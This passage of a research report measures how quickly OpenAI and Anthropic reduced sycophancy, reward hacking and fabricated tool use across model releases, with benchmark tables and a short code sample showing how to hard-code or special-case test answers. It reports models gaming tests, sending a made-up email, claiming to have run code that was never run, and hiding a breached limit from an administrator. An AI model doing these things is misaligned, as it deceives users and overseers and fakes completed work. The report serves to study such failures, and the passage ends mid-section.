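Kirgis and colleagues, a team based mainly at Princeton, independently tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played a user who was drawn to conspiracy theories, showed signs of mania or psychosis, or wanted to explore pseudoscience. Two research assistants checked each reply for eight behaviours, including sycophancy, and rated the strength of any they found from 1 to 3. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reports that the average sycophancy intensity per turn in the ordinary chat interface was 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5.

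That is a fall of 53%, smaller than OpenAI's but on much harder conversations. The two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 on individual turns), so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. The main results were the same whichever grader the researchers used.

Results from the same test for successors such as GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.2 Instant would show whether the reduction lasted. Later independent tests used different questions, so they cannot show this.

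### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Users are glad to see most failures go, but a vocal group wanted GPT-4o back. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT's menu when it launched GPT-5, and complaints soon filled a Reddit question session that Altman was hosting (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. According to Futurism, Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any final removal and a warmer GPT-5 that would be "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o".

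The warmer version of GPT-5 used phrases such as "Good question" and "Great start". OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy over the previous personality, though Futurism pointed out that OpenAI hadn't explained how praising a user's input differs from flattering them. OpenAI also gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5 lost any of its improvement.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 190 days after GPT-5 came out and 15 days after announcing the date. Until then, the people most attached to the sycophantic model could pay to keep using it. The 104-day lag measures the time until a less sycophantic model became available, so it understates these users' exposure by about six months.

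OpenAI also worked on a related failure. When it launched GPT-5, it said it was still researching emotional dependency on the chatbot and other forms of distress, which it found difficult to measure. On 3 October 2025 it updated GPT-5 Instant with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares this version with the one from 15 August on two new tests, one covering unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT and the other covering users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

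| Test | Failure rate, 15 August version | Failure rate, 3 October version | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% | 2.4% | 95% |
| Mental health | 72.7% | 7.4% | 90% |

Like OpenAI's other deliberately hard tests, these don't measure how often ordinary conversations went wrong. OpenAI estimated that the work reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. The updated model did slightly worse on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where its rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%.

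The reduction took 57 days, counted from the launch of GPT-5, when OpenAI named emotional dependency as an open problem. This starting date favours OpenAI because, as Kirgis and colleagues note, news reports of chatbots encouraging users' delusions had already multiplied over the summer. On 27 October OpenAI also revised the Model Spec to cover delusions and mania, and to discourage behaviour that could isolate users from other people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

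### Sycophancy tests of newer models

By 2026, the simplest tests of sycophancy had become too easy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports results from three such probes on four recent models, including GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The probes included tests of whether a model retracts a claim when the user pushes back and whether it goes along with a false premise. Each model was prompted in two ways, and the sycophancy rate was zero in 22 of the 24 combinations of probe, model and prompting method. The paper attributes this to the test no longer distinguishing between frontier models. The test was also small, with 720 responses in total, or 30 per combination. A model that is sycophantic 5% of the time would still have about a one in five chance of showing no sycophancy in 30 responses.

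Sycophancy still shows up in longer conversations. *SPINE* (2026) measures how often a model that first gives the correct position abandons it as the user keeps pressing. The rate rose with the number of turns for every model. Among the commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rates. Models resisted unethical requests better than questions built on a false assumption.

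In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each finding and called it expired once a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception had expired, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when challenged.

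A study by UNESCO and University College London seems to contradict this. It found that popular models quickly give up established scientific facts when users pressure them, according to BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026). The two results can both be true, because Queen and Zou classify a finding by the trend across their whole panel, and say a finding can expire even while the effect remains strong in some models. *SPINE* shows that the amount of pressure also matters.

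Results can also depend on whether researchers test a model through its consumer website or through its API, the connection that software developers use. Klem and Peters put the same questions to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both ways, and the website versions were generally more sycophantic. In the most extreme comparison, the odds of a sycophantic answer were 7.56 times as high on the website. With that difference, a model that gave sycophantic answers 20% of the time through the API would give them about 65% of the time on the website.

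In other cases, models were more sycophantic through the API. DeepSeek took both sides of the same moral conflict 43% of the time on its website and 82.3% through the API. In the Princeton conversations, GPT-4o's average sycophancy intensity was 1.66 in the chat interface and 1.98 through the API. Klem and Peters report that 96% of the 113 sycophancy studies in a recent review mainly used APIs, so most published rates may differ noticeably from what ordinary users get.

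Researchers at MIT collected two weeks of real conversations between people and a language model, and found that four of the five models they studied became more agreeable when given those conversations as context. Tests that start each question in a new chat would miss this effect.

### Whether training removes only the obvious flattery

OpenAI's method rewards a model for avoiding whatever its scoring system detects as sycophancy. Gushing praise is easy to detect, but a reply that accepts a user's one-sided account of an argument is much harder to catch because it may contain no praise or false statements. Training could therefore reduce obvious sycophancy and leave subtler forms in place, or even teach a model to please people in ways the scoring system doesn't detect.

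Researchers call one group of these subtler behaviours social sycophancy. The main test for it, ELEPHANT, uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. It checks whether a model validates a poster whom the forum judged at fault, softens deserved criticism, or accepts the poster's framing of events. It also presents the same conflict from each side to check whether the model inconsistently tells both people they did nothing wrong.

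A model that scores low on one kind of sycophancy may still score high on the other. SycEval, which mostly measures open agreement with a user's factual claims, and ELEPHANT ranked the same models in opposite orders. Klem and Peters point out that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT.

There is some evidence that the improvement in GPT-5 was uneven. In the chat interface, Kirgis and colleagues recorded about three times as much negative behaviour per turn from GPT-4o as from GPT-5, including flattery, escalation, harmful advice and encouraging delusions. GPT-5 flattered users less, but positive behaviour, such as challenging the user or calming the conversation down, increased only slightly, and the model still rarely told users they were wrong.

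Queen and Zou found a similar split across the industry. Models became much less likely to abandon a correct answer, but their tendency to adjust praise to a user's stated preference grew stronger, one of only three findings out of 50 to do so. Such a model can keep a correct arithmetic answer when a user disputes it and still tell a writer that a weak essay is good because the writer seems to like it.

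This evidence doesn't show that training against flattery causes social sycophancy, the subtler kind. To show that, researchers would need to find social sycophancy rising as obvious flattery falls within one release line, ideally by comparing two copies of a model that differ only in that training. Queen and Zou instead measured a trend across eight developers that use different methods.

The results from Yang and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the subtler kind of sycophancy was already present before the later stages of training. On ELEPHANT, their three open models scored between 41% and 53% before any fine-tuning and between 75% and 84% after training on example answers. Later training changed those scores little. If commercial models develop in the same way, a reward that targets praise at the end of training would neither create this subtler sycophancy nor change most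 of it.

It is also unclear how much of this sycophancy is a fault. Comforting someone or criticizing them gently is sometimes the right response, and the ELEPHANT paper accepts this for every part of its test except the one in which a model sides with both parties. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's models, found that more sycophantic answers also tended to be less truthful, with a correlation of 0.40, but the same AI judge gave both scores in a single pass, which may account for some of the correlation.

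Subtler sycophancy is still worth taking seriously because of its effects on people. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, published in Science in 2026, participants discussed personal conflicts with sycophantic and non-sycophantic models. Those who got sycophantic replies became 25% more convinced that they were right after a live chat, and 43% to 62% more convinced in hypothetical scenarios, as The Decoder reported. Their willingness to apologise or help resolve the conflict fell by 10% to 28%.

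## Reward hacking from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards and the choice of an end date

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and warned in the system card that the model sometimes cheated on programming tests. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, came out 87 days later and cheated far less on average. The starting date is easier to settle than it was for GPT-4o, but the end date is harder because it depends on the test. On some of Anthropic's tests, cheating had more than halved by May 2025, but on another it still hadn't halved in Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

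### Hard-coding and special-casing

Programmers check code with tests, which run it on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected answers. A coding model usually runs the tests itself and keeps editing the code until they pass. Reward hacking in this setting means getting the tests to pass without doing the task.

Suppose a user asks for a function that counts the vowels in a word, and the tests check that "banana" gives 3 and "queue" gives 4. Here are two ways to cheat:

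```python
# Hard-coding: a list of the expected answers
def count_vowels(word):
    return {"banana": 3, "queue": 4}[word]

# Special-casing: a faulty solution with an exception for one test
def count_vowels(word):
    if word == "queue":
        return 4
    return sum(word.count(v) for v in "aeio")  # misses the u
```

Both versions pass. The first crashes on any other word, and the second finds no vowels in "sun". A user who looks only at the test results will think the work is finished.

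The Claude 4 system card gives an example in which Anthropic asked models to write a function that computes the area under a curve. Anthropic deliberately gave the fourth of four tests a wrong expected answer (0.152621 instead of about 0.8427). Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a correct solution, failed to work out why the fourth test kept failing, and then hard-coded the answers to all four. When the request explicitly forbade hard-coding, it still hard-coded the fourth. Without that instruction, Claude Opus 4 also added a special case for the fourth test, but it told the user that the expected value looked wrong. With the instruction, it kept its correct code and reported the faulty test.

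### What Anthropic disclosed in February 2025

A short section of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card reports that Anthropic had noticed the model occasionally returning the expected test values directly, or changing the tests to match its code's output. The model usually did this after several failed attempts at a general solution, particularly when the tests had conflicting requirements. It often left a comment in the code marking the special case.

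Anthropic attributed the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. User testing had missed it because it was rare in normal use and mostly appeared after repeated failures. Anthropic found it in the training transcripts using automated classifiers (models that sort text into categories) and made partial fixes before launch. The company said the fixes had significantly reduced the behaviour in typical use, but gave no rates.

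The discovery date is therefore launch day, 24 February 2025. Anthropic knew of the behaviour earlier but hasn't said how much earlier. Programmers who used the model soon complained of it too, but only after the system card was published, so their reports don't change the date. Anthropic described the behaviour as occasional in February, but by May was calling it a tendency that was particularly pronounced compared with the previous model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

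The February card also suggested a workaround that developers could try immediately. They could write a system prompt asking for general solutions and watch for signs of hacking, such as unexpected edits to test files. In a test Anthropic published three months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked 78% of impossible tasks without an instruction against hard-coding and 80% with one. Such instructions may have helped more on ordinary tasks, where an honest solution exists.

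### The Claude 4 results

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025. For their system card, it compared both models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in three settings.

**Hack-prone coding tasks** were hard problems from Anthropic's training material on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown some tendency to hack. Anthropic checked that each had a reasonable honest solution. It used a classifier to look for hacks in the output and hidden tests to check whether the model's solutions worked beyond the visible tests.

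**Impossible tasks** looked like ordinary requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but a faulty test or a missing component made them unsolvable, and Anthropic didn't tell the model this. In one version, Anthropic gave minimal instructions. In the other, it asked for a general solution, forbade hard-coding and asked the model to say if the task was unreasonable.

**Training environments** are sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring. Anthropic counted how often each model had hacked in two of them.

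| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack-prone tasks, classifier | 44% | 4% | 9% |
| Hack-prone tasks, hidden tests | 23% | 12% | 13% |
| Impossible tasks, no instruction | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, told not to hack | 80% | 7% | 19% |
| First training environment | 54% | 13% | 15% |
| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |

Anthropic's corrected figures put the average fall in hard-coding at 69% for Sonnet 4 and 67% for Opus 4. Sonnet 4 is the direct successor to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the lag measured by the average fall is 87 days, or one release.

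The reductions behind the average varied widely. Sonnet 4's rate fell by 91% on the hack-prone tasks according to the classifier, but by only 48% according to the hidden tests. On the impossible tasks, it fell by 35% without an instruction not to hack. The biggest change was in how the models responded to that instruction, which had made no difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### The corrected figures

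The impossible-task figures in the original card were different:

| Model and instruction | May 2025 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, no instruction | 45% | 51% |
| Sonnet 4, told not to hack | 10% | 7% |
| Opus 4, no instruction | 47% | 51% |
| Opus 4, told not to hack | 5% | 19% |

The corrected numbers first appeared on 5 August 2025 in Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), published with Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic corrected the Claude 4 card on 2 September and recorded the change in its change log. It said that the rates without an instruction changed slightly because the sample was larger, and that the jump from 5% to 19% corrected an error in the original number.

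The correction reverses one of the card's conclusions. Anthropic originally wrote that the instruction cut hacking more than ninefold for Opus 4 and 4.5-fold for Sonnet 4, and suggested that Opus 4 might be easier to steer. With the corrected numbers, the reductions are about 2.7-fold for Opus 4 and 7.3-fold for Sonnet 4. Anthropic changed the figures in the table but left the old explanation beneath it.

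It also did not change the headline averages. A plain average of the six original rates gives a fall of 68% for Opus 4 and 70% for Sonnet 4, close to the published 67% and 69%, so Anthropic probably used a similar calculation. The corrected rates give 61% and 69%. The headline figure for Opus 4 is therefore about six points too high, but both falls still exceed the one-half threshold, and the lag stays at 87 days.

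### Later releases

Claude Opus 4.1 had the same average hack rate as Opus 4, but it did slightly worse on some of the tests, so Anthropic thought it might be somewhat more likely to hack in real use.

Anthropic replaced its reward-hacking tests in September 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It added tasks on which Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had hacked, fixed bugs in the hidden tests, and moved the impossible tasks out of Claude Code into a simpler setup. Models hack more on the new versions, so the rates are generally higher than in May, but Anthropic also ran four older models on them, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

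The table gives the rates from the new tests, followed by a set from April 2026 that doesn't match them. The average weights the four scores equally.

| Model | Hack-prone, classifier | Hack-prone, hidden tests | Impossible, no instruction | Impossible, told not to hack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests replaced, September 2025** | | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64% | 41% | 85% | 85% | 69% |
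| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% | 5% | 70% | 28% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16% | 6% | 85% | 30% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14% | 7% | 80% | 45% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 1% | 53% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 3% | 30% | 23% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 55% | 35% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 23% | 18% |
| **Figures changed again, April 2026** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 45% | 37.5% | – |
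| Claude Mythos Preview | – | – | 37.5% | 20% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 45% | 12.5% | – |

The rates for Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 come from the Opus 4.6 card. That card repeats Sonnet 4.5's scores unchanged, which suggests Anthropic was still using the September tests. The April figures for Mythos Preview come from *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of that model's card. The April figures for Opus 4.7 and the second set of figures for Opus 4.6 come from the technology site All Things How.

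The reduction first seen in Sonnet 4 held after the tests changed. Sonnet 4's average was 57% below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and Sonnet 4.5's was 73% below it. This is one of the two confirmations needed to call the reduction in the Sonnet line lasting. The second would have to come from Sonnet 4.6 or a later model.

The Opus models improved less steadily. Opus 4 only just halved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average, and Opus 4.1 reduced it by 47%, or 53% if the score from a training environment is included. When told not to hack, Opus 4.1 hacked 45% of the impossible tasks, up from 30% for Opus 4. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 then brought the average well below half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

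Progress has mostly stalled since Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 hacked the hack-prone tasks 0% or 1% of the time, leaving almost no room for improvement, though the smaller Haiku 4.5 still hacked 6% by the classifier's count. On the impossible tasks without an instruction, the Sonnet and Opus models each hacked about half the time. Anthropic described Sonnet 4.5 as half as likely to hack these tasks as earlier models, but its own table lists 53% for Sonnet 4.5 and 70% to 85% for the earlier models.

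In February 2026, Opus 4.6 was reported to hack 50% of the time without an instruction not to and 23% of the time with one. The April figures for the same model were 45% and 37.5%, so either the test or the sample must have changed. Every April figure is a multiple of 2.5%, as it would be if each model had made 40 attempts. If so, Opus 4.7 hacked 18 times without the instruction and Mythos Preview 15 times, a difference that could easily be chance. With the instruction, the number of hacks would have fallen from 15 for Opus 4.6 (37.5%) to 5 for Opus 4.7 (12.5%). That fall is harder to attribute to chance, and it suggests that Opus 4.7 follows the instruction better than Opus 4.6 but is no less likely to hack without it.

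The last of these rates is from April 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released that June, were roughly as aligned overall as Opus 4.8 and slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview. It also found that the model reasoned a significant amount about how its work would be graded, and didn't state all of that reasoning. A general assessment like this can't show whether the hack rate started falling again.

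### What Anthropic changed in training

A practice task that accepts hard-coded answers rewards them as much as a real solution. For Claude 4, Anthropic made its training environments harder to hack, adjusted the reward signal, and rewrote task instructions to match what the scoring rewarded. A model told to write a general solution but rewarded for any code that passes learns to ignore the instruction. Matching the instructions to the scoring may partly explain why the Claude 4 models responded so much better to being told not to hack, though Anthropic didn't test this separately.

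Anthropic also improved its monitoring. It repeatedly refined classifiers to catch the hard-coding seen in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other ways of gaming a task, and it trained human reviewers to spot hacks in its coding environments. It ran its new hacking tests throughout training as an early warning. Anthropic credited most of Sonnet 4.5's further improvement to continued work on environments, rewards and monitoring.

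In one training environment, the hacking rate fell from 54% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 13% for Sonnet 4 and 2% for Sonnet 4.5, which fits this account. The hack-prone tasks also came from Anthropic's training material, so some of the improvement on them may reflect practice at that kind of problem. The improvement is smallest on the impossible tasks, which are less like the training and which Anthropic calls out-of-distribution.

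Inoculation prompting addresses a different problem, the hacks that training still rewards by mistake. In November 2025 Anthropic published research showing that a model that learns to hack its training tasks can also start to misbehave in unrelated ways, including sabotage. The proposed remedy is to add an instruction during training that permits the hack or even asks for it. A model that hacks is then following instructions, so the reward does less to teach it to cheat against people's wishes. The developer leaves the instruction out when it releases the model.

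Anthropic used a prompt of this kind when training Claude Opus 4.5, encouraging the model to maximise its performance on objective grading criteria. The card cites two 2025 papers on the method, by Wichers et al. and Tan et al., who both propose bringing out an unwanted trait during training in order to suppress it afterwards.

The published hack rates show no obvious benefit from inoculation prompting. With no instruction against hacking, Opus 4.5 hacked 55% of the impossible tasks, about the same as Sonnet 4.5. When told not to hack, it hacked 35%, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.5. But the two models differ in many other ways, and hack rates are a poor measure of inoculation prompting, which is mainly meant to stop hacking from spreading into other behaviour. Inoculation prompting also can't be credited with the May 2025 reduction, which Anthropic attributed to better environments, monitoring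 and tests.

### What the percentages are percentages of

Anthropic reports hacks as a share of all the tasks in a test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly hacked when it was stuck, and a more capable model gets stuck less often. The more capable model can therefore have a lower hack rate even if it is just as likely to hack when it is stuck.

Suppose an older model gets stuck on 50 of 100 tasks and hacks 40% of those, or 20 tasks. A newer one gets stuck on 20 and also hacks 40% of those, or 8 tasks. The reported rate drops from 20% to 8%, a fall of 60%, although the models are equally likely to hack when stuck. Users still get fewer fake solutions, but the drop is weak evidence of how the newer model will behave on a problem that is too hard for it.

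Anthropic counts a hack whenever a solution written for the visible tests fails the hidden ones, so an honest mistake can count as a hack. Better programming therefore lowers the measured hacking rate too.

The impossible tasks largely avoid both problems, because no model can solve them honestly. On the September version without an instruction, Sonnet 4 hacked 18% less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both hacked 85% of the time. In Claude Code in May, Opus 4 had hacked 51% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 78%. Anthropic says that parts of the Claude Code setup made models less likely to hack. The setup apparently reduced hacking far more in Opus 4 than in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fits with Opus 4's better response to instructions.

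The choice of tasks also affects the comparison. Anthropic picked the first hack-prone tasks because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had hacked on them, so almost any other model would probably have had a lower rate. Adding tasks on which Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had hacked made the comparison fairer and raised Sonnet 4's rate from 4% to 14%. That was still 78% below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate, so most of the improvement on solvable tasks is real. The same bias now favours Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic chose none of the tasks based on that model's hacking.

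Outside researchers have built their own tests for reward hacking. ImpossibleBench takes problems from existing coding benchmarks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. A model can pass only by breaking the instructions, so the pass rate measures how often it cheats, and nobody has to judge which solutions are hacks. EvilGenie gives coding agents problems in a setting where they can hard-code answers or edit the test files, and uses hidden tests, AI judges and a check for edited files to detect hacks. Both found reward hacking in models from more than one developer.

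Their rates can't go in the same table as Anthropic's because the tasks and the definitions of a hack are different. They could be used to check Anthropic's ranking of its models if somebody ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successors under identical conditions, but that is harder now that Anthropic no longer offers Claude 3.7 Sonnet through its API.

Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's deliberately hard ones, don't reflect real-world rates, as Anthropic itself says. Its closest measure of ordinary work was a study of pilot conversations from the week of 26 January 2026 that users had rated or flagged. In these, Opus 4.6 misrepresented how much work it had finished more often than Opus 4.5 did. Anthropic also had both models continue older conversations that had gone wrong with Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, and there Opus 4.6 misrepresented its work less often than Opus 4.5. Anthropic warned that this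 second method can be biased if a model asks a question or uses a tool earlier than the original model did, because the grader then often can't judge the reply.

### New kinds of hack

As hard-coding became rarer, other shortcuts became more noticeable. Some already existed in May 2025. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 wrote tests so permissive that almost any code would pass. In one case, it wrapped its output in a special object that presented prepared content to the test. In another, it wrote code that checked which test was calling it and returned the error that test expected.

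Sonnet 4.5's more common hacks were writing tests that check a stand-in instead of the real code, and working around bugs instead of fixing them. Anthropic also noticed that the model could be overconfident and not critical enough of its own work. Anthropic had no reliable test for this, but user reports did not suggest that Sonnet 4.5 was worse than earlier models.

By February 2026 the concern had spread from code to computer use, where a model operates ordinary programs through the screen. Anthropic found Opus 4.6 slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to take blatant shortcuts testers had planted, but more likely to get around obstacles in ways the user hadn't approved. For example, when asked to forward an email that didn't exist, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote one and sent it. *Reward Hacking* reports that Mythos Preview's unwanted behaviour included deleting failing tests, making up input data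 and citing sources the model hadn't consulted.

It isn't clear that these behaviours became more frequent, because by then Anthropic was looking for more kinds of misbehaviour and giving its models longer and more varied work. Either way, a test for hard-coded answers would miss most of them, so a 0% rate on the hack-prone tasks doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 never hacks.

### Which end date to use

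The end date depends on which rate has to halve. Times in the table start from 24 February 2025, and the last three rows use the September version of the tests.

| Rate that has to halve | First model to do it | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the May 2025 scores | Claude Sonnet 4 | 87 |
| Hack-prone tasks, classifier | Claude Sonnet 4 | 87 |
| Impossible tasks, told not to hack | Claude Sonnet 4 | 87 |
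| Impossible tasks, no instruction, any Claude model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 233 |
| Impossible tasks, no instruction, Sonnet line | none up to Sonnet 4.5 | more than 217 |
| Impossible tasks, no instruction, Opus models | none up to Opus 4.6 | more than 346 |

The best figure for how long Anthropic took to reduce the failure it described in February 2025 is 87 days. The system card described a model that occasionally hard-coded answers in ordinary programming work, and the hack-prone tasks come closest to that behavior. Sonnet 4 reduced hacking on those tasks by 91% on the first version of the test and 78% on the second.

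Hacking when no honest solution exists is better treated as a separate failure class, with its own lag. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked 85% of such tasks on the September tests, so a successor would have to halve that rate, to 42.5% or less. Haiku 4.5 hacked 30%, but it belongs to Anthropic's line of small models and didn't replace Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sonnet 4.5 (53%) and Opus 4.6 (50%) missed the threshold. Mythos Preview's 37.5% would be low enough if the April test was equally hard, but no Claude 3.7 Sonnet result on that test is available for comparison.

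Developers can lower the rate in the meantime by adding an instruction not to hack. With such an instruction, Sonnet 4.5 hacked 20% of the impossible tasks, less than half its default rate. But this helps only people who know to add one, and the instruction Anthropic tested is unusually explicit, with two warnings against hard-coding and two requests to speak up if the task is unreasonable.

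## Fabricated actions in o3 and their reduction in GPT-5

A fabricated action is a model's false claim to have done something, such as running code. Users may have no way to check such a claim, whereas a hard-coded test answer leaves evidence in the code. Outside testers documented fabricated actions in OpenAI's o3 on the day of its release, 16 April 2025. OpenAI replaced o3 with GPT-5 Thinking 113 days later. The new model did better on all of OpenAI's tests for the problem, but the failure rate fell by 90% on one test and only 16% on another.

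### What Transluce found

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a pre-release version of o3 and published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) on the day o3 launched. The team gathered more than 1,000 conversations, using prompts from human testers and from AI agents it had set up to probe o3. The model had no tools in these conversations, so any claim that it had run a program was false.

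In 71 transcripts, at most about 7% of the conversations, o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the results into its answer. In one, it specified a 2021 MacBook Pro. The percentage is not an estimate of how often ordinary users met the problem, because the testers and agents were looking for it.

When users challenged o3 about an action it had fabricated, it usually defended the claim. One user asked for a large random prime number, then asked how o3 knew it was prime. o3 claimed that it had checked the number with a Python library, and it provided the program's supposed output, including timings. The number was divisible by 3. When the user pointed this out, o3 blamed a copying error and said it could not recover the real prime because it had already closed the Python session. Each excuse involved another fabricated action, so counting false claims would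 give a much higher total than counting the conversations that contain them.

Users soon reported similar fabrications by the released model, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected some of them in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*. When one user was looking for somewhere to get oatmeal, o3 claimed to have made several phone calls in eight seconds to confirm details about a café. Another user asked for sources behind a statistic on scholarships, and o3 cited private chats and in-person question sessions. Stephen McAleer, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to one complaint, "We are working on it!"

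Users don't always notice fabricated actions. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes chat logs in which a model presented invented output as the result of running code, or falsely confirmed that it had set a reminder. Some users confronted the model, but others didn't comment on the claim.

OpenAI published a related warning on the same day as Transluce's study, in its system card for o3 and o4-mini. The card described a test by Apollo Research, a company that checks models for deception. The model was given 100 computing credits and told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original one. The discovery date is therefore 16 April 2025 by either document.

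### Possible causes

Transluce proposed several causes for o3's fabricated actions but could not test them by retraining the model. Its main evidence was that OpenAI's reasoning models were more likely than its GPT models to falsely claim they had used a code tool. So something about how OpenAI trains or runs reasoning models probably makes these fabrications more common.

One proposed cause is that training rewards only the final answer, so a model can be rewarded for guessing but not for admitting that it couldn't solve the problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* gives a similar explanation for why models falsely claim to have finished a task.

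This cause has the most experimental support, although the experiments used open models much smaller than o3. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that training four open models on maths problems with reinforcement learning could cut the rate at which they declined unanswerable questions by more than 80%. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions were on average 24% worse at declining questions that have no definite answer, and often gave a firm answer after expressing doubt in their chain of thought.

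*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to Transluce's case. The researchers asked questions that a model could answer only with a particular tool, such as a clock, but gave it no tools. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, invented a tool or its output 34.8% of the time. After reinforcement learning on tool use, the rate was 41.4% if the model acted directly and 90.2% if it had to reason first. Training on maths alone also raised the rate.

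Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is the factor most closely associated with the increase. That may be right, but the version with reasoning also improved more on the training task, where its score rose from 0.22 to 0.45, compared with a rise to 0.28 without reasoning. More effective training may therefore explain some of the gap.

A second proposed cause is that **the tools were turned off**. A model trained with a code tool may act as if it still has one. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) shows that the set-up affects how models use tools. In its tests, commercial models sometimes wrote a tool request and the final answer together, before any tool could respond. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, called its tools in 61% of runs with this set-up and 93.5% with its native one. But missing tools can't fully explain o3's behaviour, because the released version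 could browse the web and run Python, and users still found it inventing things.

The third is that **OpenAI discards the chain of thought** after each reply. If a user then asks how o3 got its answer, the model no longer has its earlier reasoning and has to reconstruct it. This is a good explanation for the elaborate excuses, but not for a false claim in the first reply.

Transluce also listed causes that apply to language models generally. Models may invent things because of their initial training on text, go along with a user who assumes they ran code, or learn from human raters who reward claims they cannot check. These causes are plausible but don't explain why reasoning models were worse.

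### Signs before April 2025

Transluce also found false claims of tool use in o1 and o3-mini, so the failure predated its discovery. OpenAI had documented a similar failure seven months earlier.

OpenAI's system card for o1, dated 12 September 2024, described a monitor that checked the chain of thought and the answer together for signs that the model was deceiving the user (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI ran the monitor on about 102,000 o1-preview responses to artificial prompts, and it flagged 811 (0.79%). In 389 (0.38%), the chain of thought contained evidence that the model knew its answer was wrong.

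Most of those 389 were made-up references. In one conversation about brownie recipes, a user asked for more sources. The model wrote in its reasoning that it could not retrieve real web addresses, so it should write plausible ones. It then gave the user a dozen nonexistent references without mentioning the problem.

As in Transluce's transcripts, the model lacked a tool, made up what the tool would have returned and did not tell the user. This isn't quite a fabricated action, because the model never explicitly claimed to have visited the pages.

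The lag depends on which date one counts from:

| Starting point | Date | Time to GPT-5 Thinking | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI describes invented references in o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 329 days, about 11 months | 3 |
| Transluce documents fabricated actions in o3 | 16 April 2025 | 113 days | 1 |

The three releases are the full version of o1, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Counting the smaller o3-mini and o4-mini would make it five.

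April 2025 is the better starting date for this type of failure, because the o1 system card did not report false claims of running code and OpenAI did not include o1-preview in the tests it used to compare o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. It is still fair to criticize OpenAI for the delay since September 2024. OpenAI knew then that a reasoning model would sometimes knowingly make things up, and it released two more reasoning models before it had measured a reduction.

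### Training on impossible tasks

If every practice task has a solution, a model never earns anything by admitting failure. OpenAI therefore rewarded honest admissions on a whole set of partly or wholly impossible tasks, not just those with missing images. OpenAI built them around three situations in which earlier reasoning models had been especially deceptive:

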